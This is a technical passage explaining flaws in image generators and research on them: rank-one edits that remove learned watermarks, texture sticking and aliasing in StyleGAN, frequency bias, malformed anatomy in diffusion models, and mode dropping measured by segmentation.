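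If all the keys had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the matrix W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ would retrieve every value exactly. When it multiplies one of the keys, the terms for all the other keys are zero. But there can be at most 512 such keys in 512 dimensions, and a generator has to handle many more contexts than that. We can therefore only assume that the trained weights W₀ fit the stored pairs as closely as possible, with the smallest total squared error. Put all the keys in the columns of a matrix K and their values in the columns of V. The best fit then satisfies

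W₀C = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The matrix C records which units tend to be active together, and how often.

Now suppose we want the key k* to retrieve a new value v*. For a watermark, k* describes a location where the generator would draw lettering, and v* is the same patch of church without it. The new weights W₁ must satisfy W₁k* = v* exactly and otherwise keep the total squared error as low as possible. This is a standard least-squares problem with a constraint. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds one term to the earlier equation, with the multipliers collected in a vector Λ:

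W₁C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W₀ leaves (W₁ − W₀)C = Λk*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

To find Λ, apply both sides to k* and set the result equal to v*:

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector, d = C⁻¹k*. This vector depends only on the targeted key k* and on C, and the desired output affects only Λ. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times dᵀk, so a context for which dᵀk is zero keeps its old output.

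### A worked example with two units

Take a layer with only two units and two contexts. On a plain wall both units are active, so the key is (1, 1). On a watermarked wall only the second one is, so the key is k* = (0, 1). The value also has two numbers, the amount of stone and the amount of lettering. The layer should give (1, 0) for the plain wall and (1, 1) for the watermarked one. With semicolons separating the rows, the matrix that does this is

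W₀ = [0 1; −1 1]

Suppose that plain walls are nine times as common as watermarked ones. Adding up kkᵀ over nine plain keys and one watermarked key gives

C = [9 9; 9 10] and C⁻¹ = [10/9 −1; −1 1]

The direction of the edit is d = C⁻¹k* = (−1, 1), and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 1. We want the watermarked wall to come out as plain stone, so v* = (1, 0). The current output is (1, 1), so Λ = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). The new weights are

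W₁ = [0 1; −1 1] + [0 0; 1 −1] = [0 1; 0 0]

Both walls now come out as (1, 0), stone without lettering. The table compares this with other ways of changing the layer.

| Change | Plain wall | Watermarked wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| First unit switched off | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Second unit switched off | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Weights changed along k* | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Weights changed along C⁻¹k* | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

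Switching off the first unit puts lettering on every wall, and switching off the second removes the stone, so neither is a "watermark unit". The second unit minus the first distinguishes the watermark, since it equals 1 on watermarked walls and 0 on plain ones. The vector d is this difference. Switching off 60 units may have damaged the churches because units that contribute to watermarks can also contribute to other parts of the picture.

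The fourth row of the table shows why the formula includes C⁻¹. An edit along k* itself also removes the watermark, but it damages the plain wall, because the two keys share the second unit. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the edit away from contexts that are common in the generator's pictures. With only two contexts, it can leave the plain wall unchanged. A real layer has far more contexts than dimensions, so the formula keeps the total error low but some contexts change slightly.

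A real layer also rescales and cuts off its signals, so the formula for Λ is no longer exact. Bau and colleagues therefore kept the direction d and found Λ by gradient descent. They calculated d as the one direction that best distinguished the watermarked regions of all ten outlined pictures from ordinary variation. Their target was a picture from which switching off 30 units had cleanly removed the watermark. The final edit worked better than switching off units, probably because it could change the weights in only one direction and so could not copy that method's side effects.

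### Watermarks, doors and chairs

The edit is a causal test because it changed only the weights of one layer. The watermarks disappeared, which supports the view that the generator had learned the watermark as a rule largely separate from what it had learned about churches. The churches looked as good without the lettering as with it, so the generator had not relied on the watermark to produce them.

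Other things that a generator learns are harder to isolate. Bau and colleagues took the 20 units in Progressive GAN with the strongest effect on church doors and forced them on at single locations. On buildings this often produced a door whose size, angle and style suited the wall, and it worked especially well where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree it produced nothing. Although the units and their values were the same in each case, the later layers amplified the change much more near buildings than near trees and sky. Whether a door appears therefore depends on information about the surroundings as well as on the door units. Bau and colleagues could not explain how the later layers suppress the signal.

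A watermark doesn't depend on such information, because an agency prints it over whatever the photo shows. This may be why it was easy to separate, but the two experiments are not strictly comparable, because one removed watermarks and the other tried to add something else. Nobody reported trying to add a watermark to a chosen spot.

Switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. In generated bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training photo contains it, so the generator has learned no alternative. If so, the church watermarks were easy to remove partly because most church photos had none, and a mark on every photo might be much harder to remove.

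The rank-one method also had mixed results on other targets. An edit to replace church domes with trees changed only 49% of the dome pixels as intended. To remove glasses from faces, Bau and colleagues needed a rank-three change, and some faces still had the side pieces of the frames or the lens distortion that the generator had learned along with them.

One relationship between distant objects, however, proved easy to change. A Progressive GAN trained on kitchens drew brighter reflections on tabletops when someone added windows to the wall. Bau and colleagues found a rank-one change in a single layer that reversed this, so that adding windows dimmed the reflections. A rule that involves several parts of a picture can therefore still be controlled from one direction in one layer. Researchers have to test each correlation to find out whether it is separable.

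### Unwanted features in diffusion models

Diffusion models are harder to study in this way because the same network runs many times for each picture, and its units can behave differently when the picture is mostly noise. Researchers have still found parts of them that control specific features. The closest parallel to the church watermark is the work on lettering in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025).

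The researchers studied attention layers, which carry information from the prompt into the picture. They gave a model two prompts that differed in one word, such as the word on a sign. While the model drew the picture for the first prompt, they replaced what one attention layer computed from that prompt with what it computed from the second. If the sign then showed the second word, that layer controlled the lettering.

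| Model | Attention layers that control lettering | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 of 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 of 22 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 of 24 | 0.23% |

In DeepFloyd IF, replacing the word in that one layer raised the lettering's match with the new word from 0.244 to 0.475, where 1 is a perfect match, and lowered its match with the old word from 0.554 to 0.260. Even when Staniszewski and colleagues inserted a prompt that described a different scene, the lettering changed and the scene stayed much the same. They used this method to replace offensive words as the model generated a picture, with no extra computation.

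This shows that a few layers carry the content of the text from the prompt to the picture. Those layers may have little to do with a watermark that nobody requested, so it remains unclear where such a watermark would come from.

The problem with units that serve several purposes also appears in diffusion models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered it in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* when they tried to correct skewed output. One of their models, trained on celebrity portraits, drew about three men for every seven women. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a face's apparent gender and adjusted the most influential ones.

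For comparison, they adjusted the original units in the same way. The imbalance score below is the distance from an equal split, so 0 means perfect balance.

| Adjustment for gender | Imbalance | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 33.38 |
| Original units | 0.072 | 41.68 |
| Sparse features | 0.002 | 31.93 |

Both adjustments reduced the imbalance, but changing the original units made the pictures worse. With the churches, too, a well-chosen combination of units worked better than the units themselves.

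Other attributes were harder to separate. In the same model, the imbalance in race fell only from 0.718 to 0.447, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some racial features are difficult to identify precisely. Some features also affected more than one attribute. A feature for faces turned to the side influenced both age and gender, apparently because the model often drew older men in that pose. Adjusting it to change the share of men therefore also changes the ages.

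*SAeUron* (2025) describes a similar use of sparse autoencoders to block concepts in Stable Diffusion, such as a cartoon style. The autoencoder is trained on the model's internal activity at every stage of noise removal, and the method switches off the features for the unwanted concept while the model generates an image. It outperformed earlier methods of making a model unlearn a concept.

Most new diffusion models are transformers. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) reports tests on five of them, including versions of FLUX and Qwen-Image. Setting a few top-ranked channels to zero badly degraded the pictures, while zeroing the same number of low-ranked channels made little difference. If an unwanted feature depends on one of the important channels, removing the whole channel is not a practical way to fix it.

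Transformers have counterparts to the artifact units of Progressive GAN. A transformer represents a picture as a set of tokens, each usually standing for a small patch. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that some tokens in the middle layers take on abnormally large values. These tokens attract a large share of the network's attention but contain little information about the picture. Correcting them in both the diffusion model and the network that prepares its tokens lowered FID on ImageNet from 5.89 to 4.58.

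The main evidence against the idea that a network stores what it learns in a few specific weights comes from memorised pictures. Some diffusion models can reproduce individual training images almost exactly, and earlier researchers had stopped this by deleting small sets of weights. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) showed that this mostly hid the images, since the original prompts no longer produced them but other inputs still did. Different methods also picked out different weights for the same image. Retraining the whole network removed the images much more reliably. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that the memory of an image is spread through the network.

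A watermark that recurs on thousands of photos differs from a single memorised photo, so the church watermark may be as localised as it seems. But its absence from ordinary output is weak evidence that it has been removed from the network. Bau and colleagues counted watermarks in 1,000 randomly generated churches and did not report searching for latent codes that would bring the lettering back.

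## Misplaced whiskers and fur

Unlike captions and watermarks, whiskers belong on a cat, so a generator that draws them has learned something its makers wanted. Any mistake is in where it puts them. Fur, hair, teeth and fingers can also look right by themselves but be in the wrong place. For example, whiskers may stay at a fixed point in the frame while the cat's head moves.

The evidence about whiskers is anecdotal. Shane wrote on AI Weirdness (2019) that StyleGAN reproduced a cat's texture more easily than the position of its legs and tail. When it drew several kittens together, one looked normal and the rest "haunted". She told Live Science that it reproduced fur and the shape of an ear accurately but had difficulty putting a whole cat together.

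In 2020, Janelle Shane trained StyleGAN2 on 3,934 frames from a two-minute video of her cat sitting still. She described four of the results on AI Weirdness. One had two pupils in one eye, and another had a long, doglike nose and a blurred body. The other two looked fine, except that "something's funny about the whiskers". She didn't say what was funny about them, and nobody seems to have measured whiskers since, though there are measurements of fur, hair and whole pictures.

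### Fur that stays behind when the head moves

Changing a GAN's latent code in small steps produces a video-like sequence of pictures in which an animal may slowly turn its head. In a real video, the fur would turn with it. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) showed in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* that in StyleGAN2's sequences, much of the fur stayed at the same pixels while the head moved underneath. They called this "texture sticking". It also affected beards and skin texture in generated portraits and brushstrokes in generated paintings.

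They also showed the effect in still pictures in two ways. First, they averaged many pictures made from nearly identical latent codes. The animal is in a slightly different position in each, so the average should be blurry all over, but StyleGAN2's averages contained sharp fur. Second, they cut the same short vertical strip of pixels from every frame and laid the strips side by side. Moving hair gives an irregular pattern, but StyleGAN2's hair gave horizontal streaks.

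A GAN's training objective doesn't prevent this, because the discriminator judges one picture at a time, and each frame may be a good picture of a cat. The theorem of Goodfellow and colleagues is about which pictures the generator makes and how often, and it doesn't restrict how one picture turns into the next.

Shane's whiskers looked odd in still pictures, so texture sticking may be unrelated to them. It could still have caused the problem if the generator drew a whisker at a favoured pixel and slightly missed the muzzle, but no one has tested this.

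### How position leaks into the network

StyleGAN2's generator starts from a 4 × 4 grid and repeatedly doubles its size, adding finer detail each time. Ideally, the coarse layers set the position of the head and the later layers attach fur to it. Because convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, the later layers should have no other information about position in the frame. Karras and colleagues identified three ways this information still reaches them.

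The first is the border of the picture. A filter applied near the edge extends past it, and networks commonly fill the space outside with zeros. These zeros indicate that the edge is near, and later layers can carry this information inward.

The second is StyleGAN's noise inputs, random numbers that the network adds at each pixel to vary the fine detail. The noise is tied to the pixel grid, so it does not move with the head.

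The third, aliasing, is harder to remove. It includes traces of the pixel grid left when the network enlarges its internal pictures. Nearest-neighbour upsampling, the simplest way to double a picture's size, copies every value, so a row a, b, c, d becomes a, a, b, b, c, c, d, d. Subtracting from each pixel the one to its left then gives zero at every second pixel and usually a nonzero value at the others. A small filter can do this subtraction, so the network can distinguish odd pixels from even ones.

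Each doubling therefore leaks one binary digit of a pixel's position in each direction. Going from 4 pixels to 256 takes six doublings, which give six digits. Two more digits identify the cell in the starting grid, so eight digits specify any of the 256 columns. For example, column 77 is 01001101 in binary, where 01 identifies one of the four starting cells and the doublings supply 001101.

StyleGAN2 uses a smoother method that blends neighbouring values, which makes the clues fainter. But Karras and colleagues found that the generator learns to amplify even faint clues and combine them across scales, which fixes textures to the frame.

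Aliasing also arises when a network sets negative values to zero or shrinks them, as most do after each convolution. This creates sharp corners, which contain detail too fine for the grid. Eight samples can represent waves of up to four cycles. A wave of five cycles, measured at the same eight points, looks like a wave of three cycles. When the real wave moves right, the false one moves left, so fine detail produced this way can't follow the head properly.

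### Measuring and fixing the leaks

If the generator has no hidden information about position, shifting its input grid should shift the finished picture by the corresponding amount and change nothing else. This property is called translation equivariance. Karras and colleagues measured it in decibels:

EQ-T = 10 · log₁₀( 2² / E[(g(t_x[z₀]; w) − t_x[g(z₀; w)])²] )

Here g is the part of the generator that draws the picture, z₀ is its input grid, w is the processed latent code, and t_x is a shift by x. The left-hand picture is drawn from a shifted input grid, while the right-hand one is shifted after it is drawn. E averages the squared difference over latent codes, shifts, pixels and colour channels. The 2 is the width of the pixel range, which runs from −1 to 1. The root-mean-square error is 2 / 10^(EQ-T/20), so every extra 20 decibels divides it by ten.

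The starting grid in StyleGAN2 is a learned block of numbers with no natural way to slide it by a fraction of a cell. Karras and colleagues first replaced it with a sum of waves, which they could shift exactly, and then rebuilt the rest of the generator step by step. These are the results for a version of the FFHQ face photos in which the faces are not all aligned:

| Generator, with each change added to the last | EQ-T (dB) | Error, on a scale from −1 to 1 | FID |
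|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with an input made of waves | 16.23 | 0.31 | 4.79 |
| No noise inputs | 15.81 | 0.32 | 4.54 |
| Simplified network | 19.47 | 0.21 | 5.21 |
| Margin around the picture, better upsampling | 24.62 | 0.12 | 6.02 |
| Filters around each nonlinear step | 30.60 | 0.059 | 6.35 |
| Stronger filtering in most layers | 43.90 | 0.013 | 4.78 |
| Input that can move and rotate for each picture | 45.20 | 0.011 | 4.64 |
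| Separate filter settings for each layer | 63.01 | 0.0014 | 4.62 |
| Rotation handled as well | 66.65 | 0.0009 | 4.50 |

Judging from their videos, motion looks good above about 50 decibels. The last two rows are the two versions of StyleGAN3.

Removing the noise inputs did not help at first, because the network could still infer position from the borders and from aliasing. But when Karras and colleagues restored the noise in the finished rotation version, its score fell from 66.65 to 26.71. A single source of position information is enough to cause sticking, so testing the causes one at a time on the original network would have been misleading.

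FID was almost the same at the beginning and end, although the error had fallen more than 300-fold. FID compares collections of still pictures and does not measure how fur moves from one picture to the next.

The result for animals was similar. On 15,803 photos of cat, dog and wild animal faces, EQ-T rose from 13.83 to 64.89, and the fur moved believably with the animal. FID improved slightly, from 4.62 to 4.40.

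Since the training photos and the discriminator stayed the same, the generator must have been the main cause of texture sticking. But the photos can matter too. The original version of the animal collection had been shrunk with a poor filter, which left jagged edges lined up with the pixel grid. StyleGAN3 had trouble learning from these pictures until Karras and colleagues used a properly resized version. They expect the same difficulty with badly compressed JPEGs and retro pixel graphics, where a generator may need information about the grid to match the pictures.

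Training penalties could also contribute. StyleGAN2 has one that discourages the picture from changing as the latent code changes, which should in principle favour fur that stays in place. When Karras and colleagues switched it on in the rotation version of StyleGAN3, EQ-T rose to 71.64 instead of falling, but FID worsened to 5.98. They suspect the pictures had become slightly blurrier, which would make shifted copies easier to match.

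### Teeth and eyes

The Nvidia researchers had noticed a related fault in the first StyleGAN. When a generated head turned, its teeth or eyes sometimes stayed in place and then jumped. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues blamed progressive growing, which trains the network at low resolution first and adds layers later. Each resolution is temporarily the final one, so its layers have to produce the finest detail possible at that resolution. They keep doing so after training adds more layers, and the excess detail in the middle of the network makes it sensitive to shifts.

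StyleGAN2 therefore dropped progressive growing. Its generator has all its layers from the start and adds up their contributions to the picture, but it still learns coarse structure before fine detail. On faces, the new design lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.31. But StyleGAN2 still has texture sticking, so progressive growing was not the only reason details stay in place.

Even in StyleGAN3, the teeth do not move correctly when a head turns. Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator, which they had not redesigned, may favour front teeth at certain pixels. The training data would explain such a preference, because Nvidia had aligned all the faces in its standard collection, putting the front teeth of people looking at the camera in nearly the same place in each photo. The rotation version of StyleGAN3 had a slightly worse FID than StyleGAN2 on these aligned faces (3.07 against 2.70)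 and a slightly better one on the unaligned faces (3.66 against 3.79). The differences are small, but they are what one would expect if information about the pixel grid helps a generator only when the subjects are lined up with it.

### How a badly built cat can score well

FID also has a weakness with still pictures, because the classifier behind it relies more on texture than on shape. Karras and colleagues point out that FID may therefore rate pictures with strong cat textures as more alike than a person would. A generator that draws convincing fur on a malformed body could get too good a score.

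"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" reports that another measure, perceptual path length, matched visible quality better. It measures how much the picture changes when the latent code moves by a tiny step. Among StyleGAN's cats, the 10% with the lowest values were mostly coherent, and the 10% with the highest were often badly broken. StyleGAN averaged 924, while a StyleGAN2 network with the same FID on cats, 8.53, averaged 387.

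Karras and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for why smooth changes go with well-formed cats. When the discriminator penalizes broken pictures, the generator may improve fastest by enlarging the region of latent codes that produces good ones. The broken pictures would remain, squeezed into small regions where the output changes rapidly. If this is right, training makes malformed cats rarer without correcting the faults in them.

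### The dispute over fine detail

Whiskers and single hairs are thin, so drawing them requires high spatial frequencies, meaning patterns that repeat every few pixels. Researchers agree that GANs often get these frequencies wrong but have disagreed about whether the generator or the discriminator is responsible.

Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2022), in *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, blame the generator. They multiplied every celebrity photo by cos(π(x + y)), where x and y are the pixel's column and row. This reverses the sign of the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, which turns smooth areas into fine checks and the finest checks into smooth areas. No information is lost, and anyone can undo the change by applying it again. A GAN without a frequency bias should learn the altered photos as well as the originals. They measured FID after undoing the change:

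| GAN | Original photos | Altered photos | Altered photos, adapted generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, a simpler GAN | 20.97 | 328.72 | 20.70 |
| Progressive GAN | 8.66 | 23.12 | 17.91 |
| StyleGAN2 | 6.08 | 343.57 | 7.17 |

The adapted generator applies the checkerboard reversal as a fixed last step, so its main layers only have to draw ordinary faces. The discriminator still received altered photos and guided the adapted generator well, so Khayatkhoei and Elgammal concluded that the bias comes mainly from the generator.

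They trace it to small filters. A filter of 3 × 3 weights has only nine numbers to adjust, but a layer of 128 × 128 pixels contains thousands of frequencies, so the filter can't change one without changing its neighbours. For a filter of width k in a layer of width d, they calculate the correlation between two diagonally adjacent frequencies as

sin²(πk/d) / (k² sin²(π/d))

With k = 3, this is 0.11 in a layer 4 pixels wide, 0.65 at 8 pixels and 0.998 at 128. The finest detail depends mainly on the last and widest layers, where the filters have the least freedom, whereas every layer can contribute to coarse structure. This can't be the whole explanation, because Progressive GAN also uses convolutional filters and performed far better on the altered photos than StyleGAN2 did.

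*On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (Schwarz, Liao and Geiger) tested the generator and discriminator separately. The researchers trained the generator alone to reproduce ten pictures, calculating its error directly from the pixels. The pictures had one strong coarse pattern and one equally strong fine one. Generators that blended neighbouring pixels when upsampling, as StyleGAN2 does, reproduced the fine pattern poorly throughout training. Those that inserted zeros between pixels learned both patterns but added faint checkerboards, which an extra penalty on the frequencies could remove.

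To test the discriminator on its own, the researchers worked without a generator and used the discriminator's signal to adjust the pixels of ten pictures directly. The discriminator corrected coarse and fine patterns at about the same speed, but did poorly with faint patterns of any frequency. Fine detail is faint in natural photos, so a discriminator can seem unable to detect it. The steps that shrink pictures inside the discriminator also introduced errors into its signal.

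The two results are compatible. Altering the photos made the high frequencies strong, and Schwarz and colleagues found that discriminators handle strong frequencies well. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal's experiment therefore shows that the generator has a bias, but it doesn't rule out a problem in the discriminator with ordinary photos, where a whisker contributes very little to the total signal.

The problem was also hard to fix. Schwarz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish real LSUN cat pictures from StyleGAN2's with 92% accuracy, using only the strength of each frequency. When they added a second discriminator for those frequencies, the classifier's accuracy fell to 80%, but FID worsened from 6.5 to 8.4.

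None of these tests measured whether fine detail was in the right place. A frequency bias could make whiskers faint or exaggerated, but by itself it does not explain why they would grow from the wrong part of the face.

### Texture sticking in diffusion models

Diffusion models often use convolutions and upsampling similar to those in GANs. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) describes texture sticking in Stable Diffusion, whose decoder enlarges the compressed picture eightfold. Shifting the compressed noise by an eighth of a pixel should move the finished picture by one pixel, but it could change the picture completely. When the researchers prevented this by tying the attention layers to a reference picture, textures stuck in place for a few steps and then jumped.

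StyleGAN3's filters did not remove all the aliasing. A decoder with these filters scored 29.02 decibels on a similar shift test when its weights were random, but only 24.61 after training, so training had amplified the remaining aliasing, much as in StyleGAN2. The researchers then added a penalty for any difference between shifting the decoder's input and shifting its output, which raised the score to 33.88. They applied the same idea to the network that removes the noise.

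For the complete system, trained on faces, the score rose from 12.38 to 28.06. Tying the attention layers to a reference picture would have raised the original model's score to 21.69 without retraining. FID worsened from 14.91 to 19.05, so this model's picture quality fell as its detail became steadier, which did not happen with StyleGAN3.

### Extra legs and fingers

Diffusion models are better known for getting anatomy wrong. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) reports that most of the models it covered had trouble with hands and frequently drew animals with the wrong number of legs or heads. Shane had found the same errors in StyleGAN's cats six years earlier.

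In *One Small Step in Latent, One Giant Leap for Pixels* (2025), a GPT-based checker found no such errors in 100 pictures of 1024 × 1024 pixels. It found errors in 9% of pictures at twice that width and 19% at four times the width, most often merged objects, incorrect anatomy and merged limbs. The checker may have missed some errors, but the trend suggests that a model is more likely to produce pictures whose parts don't fit together when it has more pixels to fill.

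Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, observe that a diffusion model that fitted a finite training set perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures, so a model must fit imperfectly to draw anything new. They propose that convolutional models fit imperfectly because each pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood of surrounding pixels and the same rules apply everywhere in the picture.

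Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A model limited to neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels can also produce images with black and white blotches, as long as each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. Every small patch then fits a training picture, but the whole image resembles neither. They call the result a patch mosaic.

Larger pictures work similarly, except that the neighbourhoods start out wide and shrink as the noise disappears, to less than about five pixels across near the end. In a model trained on small pictures of clothing, two distant areas can then each turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs the picture already has, so some trousers end up with three. Kamb and Ganguli's formulas, which involve no training, predicted many of these errors picture by picture. Across four collections, the median r²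 between predicted and actual pictures was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

The same kind of leaked position information that ties fur to parts of the frame can also help a model put eyes and mouths in the right place. When Kamb and Ganguli removed the zeros around the border, models trained on handwritten digits produced something closer to a texture than to separate digits. On aligned celebrity faces, a U-Net apparently inferred each pixel's position and produced better-structured faces than a network that could not.

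The theory is less accurate for models with attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. For one such model the median r² was 0.77. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into a coherent object, which may be why newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind.

### Where the short-sightedness comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the small neighbourhoods to the design of convolutional networks. But they measured the size of the neighbourhoods in trained networks before making their predictions, so the success of those predictions shows that the networks work locally without explaining why. The U-Net could draw on the whole picture at every step and still relied on a few pixels in the late steps, so its design cannot have forced it to work locally. Lu and colleagues, who link extra fingers to the same weakness as garbled lettering, had also attributed that weakness to training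 rather than design.

In *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute misplaced detail to the training data. They follow Artem Lukoianov and others, who argued in 2025 that the neighbourhoods reflect correlations between pixels in the training pictures. In a finite collection, some of these correlations are accidental. If a dark pixel on the left happens to go with a bright one on the right in a few hundred photos, the model may learn the link as if it held generally. Misplaced detail would then be another result of spurious regularities, though ones that no person would notice in the photos.

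As a remedy, they ignore a random selection of pixels, often 80% or more, each time they calculate the training error. They justify this by calculating the effect of blanking out a share η of the pixels in each picture. Blanking multiplies the variance of each pixel by roughly 1 − η and the covariance between two pixels by (1 − η)², so blanking 80% of the pixels reduces every correlation to a fifth of its original size.

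However, the calculation does not quite describe the method, because Zhao and colleagues mask the training error, not the input pictures. Every pixel is equally likely to be included, so masking changes the average error only by a constant factor and does not change the ideal solution. Any benefit must come from how training proceeds, perhaps because the extra randomness makes it harder to memorise accidental patterns.

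Masking helped most when data were scarce. It lowered FID from 13.72 to 5.10 on 10,000 celebrity photos and from 25.99 to 15.58 on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, but only from 4.98 to 4.83 on the whole of ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures. This fits the idea that small collections contain more accidental patterns, though FID is a poor test of whether the parts of a picture are consistent with one another.

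Zhao and colleagues therefore counted errors directly. They trained models on 500 simple pictures of squares and triangles and generated 5,000 new ones with each. Without masking, 3,899 had stray clusters of pixels, and with half the pixels masked, 792 did. They also trained on photos of hands and counted fingers in 1,000 generated pictures per model:

| Error | Without masking | With 80% masked |
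|---|---|---|
| Six fingers | 26 | 8 |
| Four fingers | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 35 | 22 |

The drop in six-fingered hands is probably too large to be due to chance, but the drop in the total could be. Some of the improvement may have come from a general tendency to draw fewer fingers, since four-fingered hands became more common.

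## Missing people and skewed faces

A generator that draws flawless churches may still put people in front of them too rarely. Researchers call it mode dropping when some kind of content in the training pictures never appears in the output. FID is a poor guide to such errors because it reduces the differences between two collections of pictures to one number, which doesn't identify what is missing.

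In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran a segmentation network with 336 classes on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 photos from the same LSUN category, then compared the area each class covered. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms generated too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

They summarised the differences in a Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

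FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^(1/2))

Here μ_g and μ_t are the average areas of every class in the generated pictures and the training photos. The covariance matrices Σ_g and Σ_t describe how much the areas vary and which classes appear together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. This is FID's formula with object areas in place of a classifier's features. For a single class it reduces to (μ_g − μ_t)² + (σ_g − σ_t)², where σ is the standard deviation. If people covered 2% of the average photo and 1% of the average generated picture, with standard deviations of 5 and 3, the distance would be 1² + 2² = 5.

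| Pictures compared with LSUN's bedroom photos | FSD (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of the same photos | 5.57 |

The last row shows how much distance chance alone produces. WGAN-GP, the oldest of the three, drew too few beds and curtains. StyleGAN got those about right but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. The formula squares differences in area, so large objects dominate the score, and a generator could omit every small figure in the background with little effect on it. The class-by-class comparison is therefore more informative about people than the total.

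### Tracing a missing person

A segmentation network counts only what it recognises, so a low count for people could mean that the generator drew none or drew them too badly to recognise. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took photos that contained people and searched for the closest picture the generator could make to each one.

The obvious method is to adjust the latent code until the output matches the photo. This had worked for small GANs, but it failed on the 15-layer Progressive GAN even when the target was one of the GAN's own pictures. So if a person was missing from the match, the cause might be the search rather than the GAN.

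Bau and colleagues solved an easier problem, which they call layer inversion. They split the generator into a few early layers, which turn the latent code z into an intermediate result r, and the remaining layers G_f, which turn r into a picture. G_f can make every picture that the whole generator can make, and possibly others, since r no longer has to come from a latent code. Anything that G_f cannot draw is therefore also beyond the whole generator. The search has three steps:

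1. Train a small network to undo each layer, and chain these networks together to estimate a latent code for the photo.
2. Run that code through the early layers to get a starting value for r.
3. Improve r by making small changes at each early layer until G_f(r) is as close to the photo as possible, with a penalty on large changes.

The method was more than 99% accurate on pictures the GAN had made. On photos of churches, it reproduced the building but left out the parallel bars of a fence and large human figures, with no smears or distorted bodies where the people had been. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

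This is strong evidence that the generator cannot draw the missing people, but it isn't quite proof. The accuracy test used pictures for which a perfect match existed. The penalty in step 3 also keeps the search near its starting point, so the search might miss a setting of r further away that produces a person.

### Why a GAN can afford to drop people

Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Bau and colleagues point out that the church generator neglected people even though people appear in the photos more often than fountains do.

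Another reason is that leaving people out barely lowers the generator's score, as with the captions in the earlier invented example. If 10% of church photos show people and the generator draws none, an ideal discriminator gives its empty churches about 0.47, just below the 0.5 a perfect generator would get. If the generator draws a person with a misshapen head, the picture resembles no photo and scores close to 0. Training therefore tends to remove people from the pictures before the generator learns to draw them well.

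Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, describe a related cause in the training objective. With an ideal discriminator, the usual practice of maximising log D(G(z)) amounts to minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence minus a bounded quantity. The reverse divergence is

KL(p_g ‖ p_data) = E[log(p_g(x) / p_data(x))]

where the average runs over generated pictures. Pictures that the generator never makes don't enter it. For the empty churches it equals log(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11. The forward divergence, KL(p_data ‖ p_g), averages over training pictures instead, and it is infinite if the generator gives any of them zero probability. Maximum likelihood, the traditional way to fit a statistical model, minimises the forward version and so makes dropping anything very costly. Li and Malik warn that the result about the reverse divergence assumes access to the true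 distribution. With a finite set of photos the reverse divergence isn't even defined for a generator that makes new pictures, so the argument explains a tendency rather than predicting what a particular GAN will drop.

Real discriminators also have a limited size. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) summarises a theorem by Sanjeev Arora and others, which shows that a generator can come within ε of the best possible score against a discriminator of size p while producing only on the order of p log p / ε² different images. The generator therefore needs more variety to do well against a larger discriminator, but it never needs the full variety as long as the discriminator is finite.

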